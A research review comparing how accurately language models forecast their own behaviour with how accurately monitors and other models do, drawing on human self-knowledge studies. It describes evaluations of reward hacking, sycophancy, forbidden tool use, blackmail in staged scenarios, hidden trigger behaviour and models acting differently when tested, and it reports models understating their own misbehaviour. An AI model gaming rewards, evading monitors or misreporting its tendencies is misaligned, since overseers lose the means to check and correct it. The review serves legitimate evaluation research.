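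The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were accurate about judgments of intelligence, where most people know what ought to matter. The readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts correlated only between −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly.

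This theory therefore predicts that an observer will explain a person's choice as accurately as the person does. The observer does better only with better information, such as a tally of which stockings people chose. The person can also do better, because they know what they intended and what they were paying attention to. But this private knowledge can lead them to blame something vivid that had no effect on the choice, while an observer who never knew about it won't.

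Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also asked what caused particular responses, which is a different question from how often someone behaves a certain way.

Language models seem to have a similar problem with explanations. When they use a hint planted in a prompt without acknowledging it, they resemble the students who left out the word pairs. In the temperature experiments by Song and colleagues, models judging themselves and models judging others also did equally well, as predicted.

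The shared theories could come from text about AI assistants, which is common in training data. A model asked whether it flatters users might repeat what people have written about chatbots. A second model trained on similar text would then give much the same answer, and neither would have an advantage. This account is an inference, but Nisbett and Wilson proposed a way to check the same idea in people. They recommended comparing how stockbrokers say they weigh information with how they think the average stockbroker does. The equivalent control for language models is a generic-agent question, which asks a model how a typical model would behave.

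### Intentions and base rates

When people predict their own behaviour, they rely heavily on what they intend to do and give too little weight to the base rate, which is how often people in that situation do it. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes several experiments on this, including some Dunning ran with Nicholas Epley. Participants predicted what they and others would do, and the researchers then measured what people did.

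| Behaviour | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping pick up a spilled puzzle, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping pick up a spilled puzzle, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

Every prediction is too high, but the predictions for others are always closer to the actual outcome. Dunning's explanation is that people understand the pressures that affect others but exempt themselves from them. For example, people emphasise past results when predicting someone else's exam score, but emphasise the score they are aiming for when predicting their own.

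People who ignore base rates can greatly overstate how likely they are to vote, but their predictions can still distinguish likely voters from unlikely ones. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions of whether they would vote correlated 0.51 with whether they did. The correlation was about the same, 0.48, for predictions by peers who knew five facts about each student's view of the election.

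The puzzle experiment is different because it compares situations. Participants gave themselves the same chance of helping whether they were alone or in a group, so their self-predictions couldn't be used to rank the two situations, even if they could be used to rank people well. Their predictions for others were 22 points lower in the group, close to the actual drop of 27.

Outsiders also need to know that a pressure exists, and they don't automatically understand how situations affect people. Nisbett and Wilson cite earlier research by Latané and Darley on how bystanders affect people's willingness to help someone in distress. Outsiders in that research wrongly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone. The puzzle was a much less serious situation, which may explain why the results conflict.

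Cultural differences suggest that the bias isn't an unavoidable result of judging oneself. In a study at a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave away about as many as predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour accurately.

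A language model's counterpart to an intention might be its description of how it is supposed to behave. If a model is asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, its answer could reflect the standard of accuracy it learned in post-training and be the same low figure for every subject. A cross-model mean would avoid this error because it uses only measured behaviour. This explanation is an inference, and other causes could produce the same uniform answers.

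People also sometimes mistake what they thought for what they did. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, Vazire recalls listening to recordings of her daily life and being struck by how often she was silent. Thoughts she remembered having, and believed she had expressed, were not on the recordings.

Dunning advises people either to ask what others would do in their place or to let someone who knows a little about them make the prediction. For a language model, the first means asking what a generic agent would do, and the second means using an external monitor. The generic question would help only if the model understands agents in general better than it understands itself. If its generic answers are just as wrong, the model doesn't know how such systems behave, rather than knowing and exempting itself.

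### Four steps to an accurate judgment

The psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model, a theory published in 1995, describes what has to go right before anyone can judge a trait accurately. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* illustrates its four steps with courage:

1. Relevance: the person does something that reveals the trait, such as rescuing a family from a burning building.
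2. Availability: this happens where the judge can see it.
3. Detection: the judge notices it.
4. Use, which Funder calls utilization: the judge interprets it correctly, as a sign of courage.

The judgment fails if any step does. People judging themselves have a large advantage in availability. As W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* points out, only you can know how you act at home, at school and at work, and with both friends and enemies.

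But a trait is a comparison between people, and people mostly see what they do, not what others would do in their place. W. W. Norton gives the example of Lenny Skutnik, who jumped into the icy Potomac River in 1982 to save a woman after a plane crash. Skutnik was reluctant to take credit and said he had acted without thinking. Dozens of other people had watched from the shore, so it was obvious to everyone else that his behaviour was unusual.

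A language model may lack even the advantage in availability. Unless the developer supplies a record, it starts each conversation without access to its earlier ones, so it can't review how it treated other users. Training could have left some trace of its past behaviour in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but the model might not be able to report that trace even if it influences its behaviour. We can only infer how much the missing record harms self-reports until experimenters give models the record and test whether their predictions improve.

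A monitor, on the other hand, can have far more data than any friend or spouse. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs, independently each time, an observer has a 2% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. Software can search all the transcripts for a particular event, and measured rates from other situations can help the monitor interpret what it finds. But unless an experiment varies how much the monitor sees, we can only infer that these advantages explain its better predictions.

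Seeing more runs doesn't help a monitor if none of them bring out the tendency. W. W. Norton notes that people reveal more about their personalities at a party than on a bus, where nearly everyone just sits. A monitor that reads thousands of routine coding sessions may learn little about how a model reacts to an angry user. Developers can stage the right situation, but this fails if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

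Monitors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Blackman and Funder (1998) had people judge strangers after watching 5 to 30 minutes of video. With more video, agreement among the judges barely rose (the correlation went from 0.24 to 0.26), but their ratings matched the strangers' self-descriptions better (0.21 to 0.27). W. W. Norton attributes this to early impressions relying on stereotypes that the judges share. Several monitors built on similar language models could also share stereotypes about AI assistants, so their agreement after one short transcript would be weak evidence that they are right.

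### Predictions for four tendencies

The human asymmetry model and these differences between people and language models suggest whether the monitor or the target should predict a tendency better. The table assumes that the monitor has a record of the target's past behaviour and that the target answers in a new conversation without that record. "Ahead" means having higher ordering accuracy.

| | Weakly evaluative | Strongly evaluative |
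|---|---|---|
| **Easy to observe** | Verbosity: monitor slightly ahead | Sycophancy: monitor clearly ahead |
| **Hard to observe** | Unexpressed preference: target ahead, if it has privileged access | Behaviour behind a rare trigger: neither reliable until the monitor's evidence includes the trigger |

People and their observers should be about equally good at judging a trait like verbosity. With a language model, the monitor should do slightly better than the target because it can count words in past answers, though the target can probably predict that an essay question gets a longer reply than a yes-or-no one. Sycophancy is also visible in transcripts, but training may have taught the model to deny it. If the model denied it completely, or more in some cases than in others, its self-reports would be worse at ranking those cases by how sycophantic it is.

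A target model that has never had a choice of tasks might have an unexpressed preference for one kind. Transcripts would show little of this preference, so the target should predict it better than the monitor if it has any inside information. Researchers could check the predictions by later offering the target the choice. If the target has no inside information, it should only match a monitor that makes a sensible guess.

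Some behaviour appears only after a rare trigger. For example, a model might write insecure code only when its instructions contain a certain phrase. A monitor could read thousands of ordinary runs without seeing this, and the model might not know about it or might deny it. Vazire's best guess at who would know such traits in a person is their spouse. The nearest equivalent for a language model may be a monitor with access to its training data or activations.

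Experiments could contradict any of these predictions. Comparing verbosity with sycophancy is especially informative because the monitor has the same memory advantage on both. If the monitor leads by the same margin on both, the target's missing record is enough to explain the lead, and evaluativeness may not matter for language models as it does for people. If the lead on sycophancy disappears once the target receives the same record, the target mainly lacked information, and training it to be more candid would do little to improve its ordering.

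## Questionnaire studies: what models say about themselves and what they do

To compare a neutral trait such as verbosity with one that developers care more about, researchers need self-reports and behavioural data for both, preferably from many models. Questionnaires are an easy way to collect the self-reports. Most studies have used personality tests written for people, and the answers have usually predicted behaviour poorly. This could be because models describe themselves badly or because human traits such as extraversion don't capture how models differ.

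Contreras tried to separate these explanations by writing 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. If human traits were the problem, self-reports on these items should match behaviour better.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Models rated 240 of the items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These items were statements about habits rather than feelings, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half described the opposite of the habit being measured, so that a model that tended to agree with everything wouldn't score high on every trait. Each of the other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible responses.

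The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds statements whose ratings rise and fall together across models, to sort 100 of the 240 statements into five traits. The models' self-descriptions were very stable. For every trait, scores from the first 15 runs had a correlation of at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15.

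To measure behaviour, Contreras gave every model 20 everyday user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the replies on one statement per trait. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same statements.

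The table shows how closely the three sources agreed on the ordering of the 25 models.

| Trait | A high scorer... | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
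| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models differed, but the models' self-reports had little relationship to either group's ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.07 to 0.18, so even a moderate average relationship is unlikely. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this result, since correcting for it leaves the correlation for every trait except verbosity between −0.18 and 0.26.

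### Why verbosity and guardedness differ

The correlation of 0.40 between models' self-reported verbosity and people's ratings of it is stronger than it looks, because the ratings were unreliable. Their reliability was only 0.31, which means that two equally large sets of ratings of the same models would correlate at roughly 0.31. Even a perfect self-report could therefore correlate with the ratings at only about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. The observed correlation is 71% of that maximum.

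A model that calls itself verbose doesn't necessarily write long replies. Self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with word count, while people's verbosity ratings correlated 0.44 with it. Self-reports correlated most strongly, at 0.35, with offers to do more, such as "let me know" or "would you like". This makes sense because many of the questionnaire's statements were about unrequested additions rather than length.

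The result for guardedness is more surprising. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, and their ratings agreed with the judges' more closely on it than on any other trait. Raters could evidently tell which models held back, but the models' own scores tended, if anything, slightly toward the reverse order. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little less guarded than average, while people rated it far above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself among the least guarded models, but people placed it slightly above average.

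Observability therefore can't be the whole explanation. Contreras suggests that training emphasizes caution more than elaboration, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. That would match the human pattern for evaluative traits. But the models did not all claim to be careful, with average guardedness scores ranging from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash. The explanation works only if training affected different models' self-descriptions differently. Deference is a better example of a shared self-image, since every model scored itself below 2.

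The questionnaire may also partly explain the guardedness result. Only six of the 16 statements in this group came from the set about refusals. Others concerned being "functional rather than personable" or relying on standard sources, which needn't make a model hold back from a request. Most of the 20 requests also gave models little reason for caution. On the four requests chosen for this trait, self-reports and people's ratings correlated 0.35, but this figure is based on only six to nine ratings per model and could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation across all requests, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

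The judges' results provide a rough test of whether an external monitor's advantage is larger for more evaluative traits. The judges matched people's ratings slightly better than the self-reports did on verbosity (0.53 against 0.40) and much better on guardedness (0.63 against −0.14). This is the expected pattern if guardedness is the more evaluative trait, but Contreras did not measure how evaluative the traits are. The judges could also read the replies, while the models described themselves without any record of what they had written.

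With only 25 models, even the contrast between the two traits is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.18 to 0.70 for verbosity and from −0.49 to 0.16 for guardedness. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Some of the 25 models also come from the same developer and share training data and methods, so together they provide less information than 25 unrelated models would. Verbosity depends especially on OpenAI's four models. When they are removed, the questionnaire statements for verbosity no longer group together in the same way.

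### A bias that model judges may share

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated much more strongly with the model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). Some of that gap could be noise, since the judges rated all 2,500 replies and people rated only 300, but correcting for noise raises the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26.

Contreras tested whether all three sources could simply be measuring the same quality with different amounts of error. Suppose the self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings have correlations *s*, *p* and *j* with that quality, none of them negative. If they have nothing else in common, then:

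- self-reports and people correlate *s* × *p*;
- self-reports and judges correlate *s* × *j*;
- people and judges correlate *p* × *j*.

Multiplying the last two correlations gives *s* × *p* × *j*², which can't exceed *s* × *p* because *j* is at most 1. So the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, which suggests that the self-reports and the judges share something that people's ratings lack. However, the uncertainty is large enough that all three could still reflect a single quality.

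Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings from 0.53 to 0.67, so any bias the models and judges share isn't a simple preference for long or heavily formatted replies. Contreras thinks they may have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model that fits this idea could rate itself as responsive and get high ratings from the judges even if people didn't find it especially responsive.

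Adding more model judges would not remove such a bias, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from judge to judge. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, about twice the figure for people, which shows how strongly a panel can rely on one feature. If a model's self-report agrees with a model-based monitor, a developer therefore shouldn't count the two as independent evidence until people have checked a sample of the behaviour.

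### Personality tests, advice and observers

Other studies have found similar gaps using human traits. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (how well someone controls their own behaviour). They then measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty about confidence. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance.

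Han and colleagues also gave models a persona, meaning a character to play. Models with an agreeable persona rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed. A self-controlled persona changed models' questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on their risk-taking.

These results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they may seem. A model's self-reports could predict its behaviour consistently, but in a different pattern from people's, and this scoring would count that as a failure. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20.

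Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. They then turned the rewritten statements into 2,262 situational judgement tests, each describing a user's dilemma and offering one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it.

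In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people on the panel preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking immediately. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice only on dilemmas that divided people, because a model might reasonably set aside its usual tendency when one option is clearly better.

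All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This mismatch is hard to interpret because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of impulsive advice. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait, which is more telling. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement was not consistently associated with advice that matched it, and for several traits the association was negative.

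The models had to choose one option in at most two sentences, though they would often have hedged if allowed to answer freely. So the tests measure which option a model favors when a user insists on a clear answer, and its usual advice might look less impulsive.

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, compared self-ratings with observers' ratings. They gave each of 100 GPT-4o agents a personality, such as "timid, silent, unsociable", and had it talk to 15 other GPT-4o agents playing friends, relatives or colleagues. The 15 observers did not know the assigned personality. The agent and its observers then each filled in a Big Five questionnaire about the agent.

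The agents' self-ratings correlated with their assigned personalities at 0.93 to 0.97, and the observers' ratings at 0.55 to 0.86. But the agents still had the description of their personality in the prompt when they rated themselves, so they could have copied it. Ratings from a small group of people who read the conversations provided a better test. On three traits, these correlated more strongly with the observers' ratings than with the self-ratings (0.85 against 0.63 for agreeableness, 0.42 against 0.22 for neuroticism and 0.48 against −0.25 for openness). On extraversion and conscientiousness, the self-ratings were marginally closer to people's ratings.

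The observers rated the agents as more agreeable than the agents rated themselves, by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, and as more conscientious by 0.39 points. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o remains fairly pleasant even when told to be disagreeable, while its self-rating matches the instruction. However, the observers were also GPT-4o and may have been lenient, so we can't tell from the gap how far off the self-ratings were.

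### When specific questions predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and several of the same colleagues later asked whether broad personality questions were to blame. They used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes towards that particular action. A model rated how carefully it intended to turn over cards in a particular game, rather than how cautious it is in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

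Within a single conversation, the specific questions did almost as well for models, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Big Five questions did no better than 0.07 on any of the three. With the implicit bias test included, correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that test, models sort words in ways that can reveal stereotypes.

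The next table shows the results when the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. The last column shows how closely the models' behaviour in the two arrangements matched.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
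| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared because the questionnaire itself had been influencing the behaviour. For honesty, most of the link remained, which is the study's best evidence that a self-report can reflect a lasting tendency. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks.

When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid implicit bias, its answers tended to be more stereotyped, and this inverse relationship was stable. A developer who took the self-reports at face value would therefore rank the answers in the wrong order, but could still use the reports to predict behaviour after measuring the relationship.

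These findings contradict Contreras's less directly than they appear to. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model under about 54 conditions, varying its settings, its instructions and the behaviour the questions described. Their correlations show whether a model's behaviour changes with its self-report across those conditions, whereas Contreras's show whether self-reports can distinguish one model from another. A model's self-reports could track its behaviour across conditions and still be useless for comparing it with other models.

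### Stated preferences

A model can also report what it prefers, and researchers can check whether its later behaviour follows those preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 entities a user might donate to. Rankings based on these choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly.

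In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. Rankings based on the answers correlated 0.94 to 0.98 with the stated preferences. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The sycophancy result of Kocielnik and colleagues could be due to a questionnaire that was still in the conversation, but these correlations can't be.

But asking a model which charity it prefers is very similar to asking which one a user should support. The prompt for choosing between two entities also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to give their own opinion. Refusals are a somewhat harder test, and all five models refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

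The link became much weaker when the preference was irrelevant to the task. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear relationship. On longer agentic tasks, stated preferences had no detectable effect on performance.

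Preferences may still affect how hard a model works in other circumstances. *Value Leakage* reports a 2026 experiment in which models worked on an agentic task that led to a donation, and their persistence depended on who would receive the money. A model could keep trying for longer without completing more tasks.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between seven models' behaviour and their preferences among outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The gap appeared even though the models chose very consistently between these outcomes. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94%.

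*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard one-off questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games, where the outcome also depends on another player. The answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the choices did. Training may have taught the models to give approved answers to such questions, or strategic games may call for different behaviour than one-off choices do.

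### Reliable answers and valid ones

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives similar results each time, and valid if those results match what it is supposed to measure. If a model always gave itself the same guardedness score, the questionnaire would be reliable for that trait, even if the score had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire passed the usual reliability checks, but for most traits its scores did not predict how people would rate the models.

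Some changes make self-reports more reliable without making them more valid. Han and colleagues found that models gave steadier answers after post-training than before it, but those answers still predicted behaviour poorly. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not restore the link with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

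Contreras's 60 situation items covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour as the 240 statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. They can't both be highly accurate, because if two uncorrelated scores predict the same behaviour equally well, neither can correlate with it above about 0.71. Contreras used only the statements, which models rated for agreement, to predict behaviour, so the poor result may not apply to other ways of asking a model about itself.

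Researchers also can't learn much about level bias from agreement ratings. If a model rates its sycophancy 2 out of 5, that could mean it will abandon 10% of its correct answers or 40%, so researchers can't tell how far off the rating is. To measure that error, they have to ask the model to estimate a rate and then count how often the behaviour occurs.

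## Forecasting studies: predicting how often a model will misbehave

Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often, in each exam subject, it would abandon correct answers under pushback. It answered 0% every time, so its answers didn't help identify the subjects where it was most likely to do so.

They then made the task much easier by giving Llama the actual exam questions and the user's objections, one at a time, and having it predict what it would do in each case. The average of these predictions was its forecast for the subject. This method, which they call item-informed self-prediction, ranked the subjects with a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the cross-model mean, which required no queries to Llama.

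With only 57 subjects, chance alone could produce a gap of that size between two correlations. The case for the outside forecast depends on whether the gap also appears across many models and kinds of behaviour.

### Nine tests and twelve models

The study used nine evaluations. Within each one, every method had to predict which situations would produce more of the behaviour.

| Evaluation | What the researchers counted |
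|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Correct exam answers given up after a user objects |
| Capability | Correct exam answers |
| Reward hacking | Wrong exam answers chosen because they earn more points |
| DiscrimEval | Differences in favourable decisions, such as loans, between demographic groups |
| MASK | Statements that contradict what the model otherwise gives as true, made under pressure |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
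| τ² policy | Bookings or changes that break an airline's rules, made for an insistent customer |
| τ² transfer | Customers handed over to a human agent |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, in staged scenarios |

The twelve "models" include only nine distinct ones. Six are small or mid-sized, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) are each counted twice, once with a low level of reasoning before answering and once with none.

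Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each of their 15 prediction methods on one set of situations and scored the methods on a separate test set, which they used only once. The agentic misalignment evaluation had no situations set aside for tuning, so it also shows how the methods perform without them. Before scoring the test set, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, of which nine occurred as stated, one occurred partly and three did not occur. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the behaviour never varied or the measurements were too noisy to rank.

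### What more information added

The next table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Information available | Target predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (generic-agent question) |
| The target's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (generic-agent question) |
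| Other models' measured rates in the same situations | – | 0.53 (cross-model mean) |

More information improved the targets' forecasts, but no target beat the comparison at any level of information. The cross-model mean did best by a wide margin, though it also had the best information. Calculating it requires having already measured other models in the same situations, so Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a measure of how much behaviour models share and don't expect self-reports to beat it.

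The comparison with an outside analyst is fairer because the analyst and the target model received the same record. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also knew the name of the model it was profiling. Its lead over the targets averaged 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude Sonnet 4 might be better at reading records than some of the targets, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read all six models' histories. The models predicted about as well from their own histories as from the others', with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25. The useful information was in the record, and having produced the behaviour did not help a model interpret that record.

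On sycophancy, the outsider's lead disappears once the target sees the same record, which was the test proposed earlier. Targets with their own histories scored 0.38 and the analyst scored 0.37, so the targets had mainly lacked information. On lying under pressure, however, the analyst scored 0.66 and the targets scored 0.21. A model may be biased against drawing an unflattering conclusion from its own record in that evaluation, but each correlation is based on only nine situations.

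### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The generic-agent question tests whether a correct forecast depends on self-knowledge. When models saw the exact questions, asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about "you". Self-prediction was 0.03 worse on average (interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any real advantage from asking about the model itself is likely to be small.

The generic question might still have led a model to predict its own behavior, because the description of the situation addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. The two versions again produced equally accurate forecasts. But when the model was given only a description, this rewriting also cut the accuracy of the generic forecasts from 0.19 to 0.06. The generic question's advantage in the first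 row of the table therefore depends on its wording, and developers can't rely on a generic question to be more accurate than a self-report.

If a model knows something about itself, its forecasts about itself should match its own behaviour more closely than other models' behaviour. When models saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models'. The average of the other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a target model's behaviour better than the target's own forecast did (0.35 against 0.24), but some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which reduces noise.

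Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six smaller models about each other by name. Llama-3.3-70B predicted its own exam accuracy across subjects with a correlation of 0.07. The other five predicted Llama's accuracy with correlations from 0.29 to 0.50. Llama was the extreme case. On average, the six models predicted themselves as accurately as they predicted each other.

This fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their own behaviour with shared theories. Models seem to base their self-reports on a common picture of AI assistants, and training does not reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' self-reports correlated 0.74 with one another but only 0.35 with the reporting model's behaviour.

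Inconsistent answers don't explain the weak self-reports, since repeated sets of answers correlated between 0.8 and 0.95. Giving models a more discreet way to answer didn't help either. In a list experiment, a model reports only how many of several behaviours it would engage in, and researchers compare that total with the total for a list that omits the sensitive behaviour. The model never has to admit to the sensitive behaviour, yet the resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. One unusual prompt worked for Llama 4 Maverick but failed on the other models. It combined slang with a line stating that models do this all the time, and it turned Maverick's flat denials about forbidden tools into forecasts with a correlation of about 0.47.

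### The flattering shift

Asking a model about "you" instead of a generic agent changes its forecast, even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so the findings need confirming on new data.

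The shift sometimes destroys the ordering of situations as well, because the forecasts pile up at the end of the scale. On PropensityBench, models that had only a description answered questions about "you" with flat denial, while their answers about a generic agent still ranked situations with a correlation of 0.26. When models saw the exact questions, the correlations were 0.06 for "you" and 0.43 for a generic agent.

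The models denied reward hacking more strongly when it was described explicitly. When asked about it in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% and DeepSeek V4 Flash predicted 44%. When told that it meant choosing a wrong answer for points, they predicted 0% and 8%.

But self-flattery can't fully explain why the self-reports were poor. They predicted exam accuracy across subjects (0.06) no better than they predicted sycophancy (0.03), even though exam accuracy involves nothing shameful to deny. Models evidently lacked usable information about both.

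The generic answer also differs from the self-report in more than bias, since the two often rank situations differently. Generic answers were less biased on average, but they weren't closer to the truth in a typical case. With only a description, self-reports were 19 points too low on average and generic answers 7 points too low, yet the average error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic answers. The generic answers were 31 points too high on reward hacking, which offset underestimates on other evaluations, while self-reports on reward hacking were only 2 points too low. The cross-model mean had almost no overall bias and an average error of 18 points.

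### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that the larger models know themselves better. They compared the groups on only four text-only evaluations, because some large models misbehaved too rarely on the others. The larger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. They had hoped to rule out even an advantage of 0.05, which makes this one of the three outcomes that didn't match their expectations.

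Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports, with a correlation of 0.48. With so few entries, that could easily be chance, but it is still the trend most likely to hold up in a larger sample.

When GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could reason first, their forecasts from the exact questions improved by 0.06 and 0.19, respectively. Their answers to the generic question improved more, by 0.26 and 0.28. Reasoning seems to have helped these models work out how an AI system would respond to a question, without particularly helping them describe themselves.

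### How much there was to know

A weak self-report matters less if all models behave alike, because each model then has little to report that is specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (*r*/*c*)². Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any forecaster could reach. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the cross-model mean explains about 44% of the measurable variation, and the other 56% is specific to the model.

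The table lists the evaluations from the least to the most model-specific, where they give a figure.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Self-report | Exact questions, "you" | Exact questions, generic | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4% | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 10% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| PropensityBench | 62% | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
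| τ² transfer | 69% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 76% | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| τ² policy | 97% | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing to the cross-model mean when predicting exam accuracy. DiscrimEval is more informative because models differ a lot on it, and asking about "you" still did no better than asking about a generic agent. On the two τ² evaluations, the target's own forecasts did better than the generic ones, but all the correlations were low.

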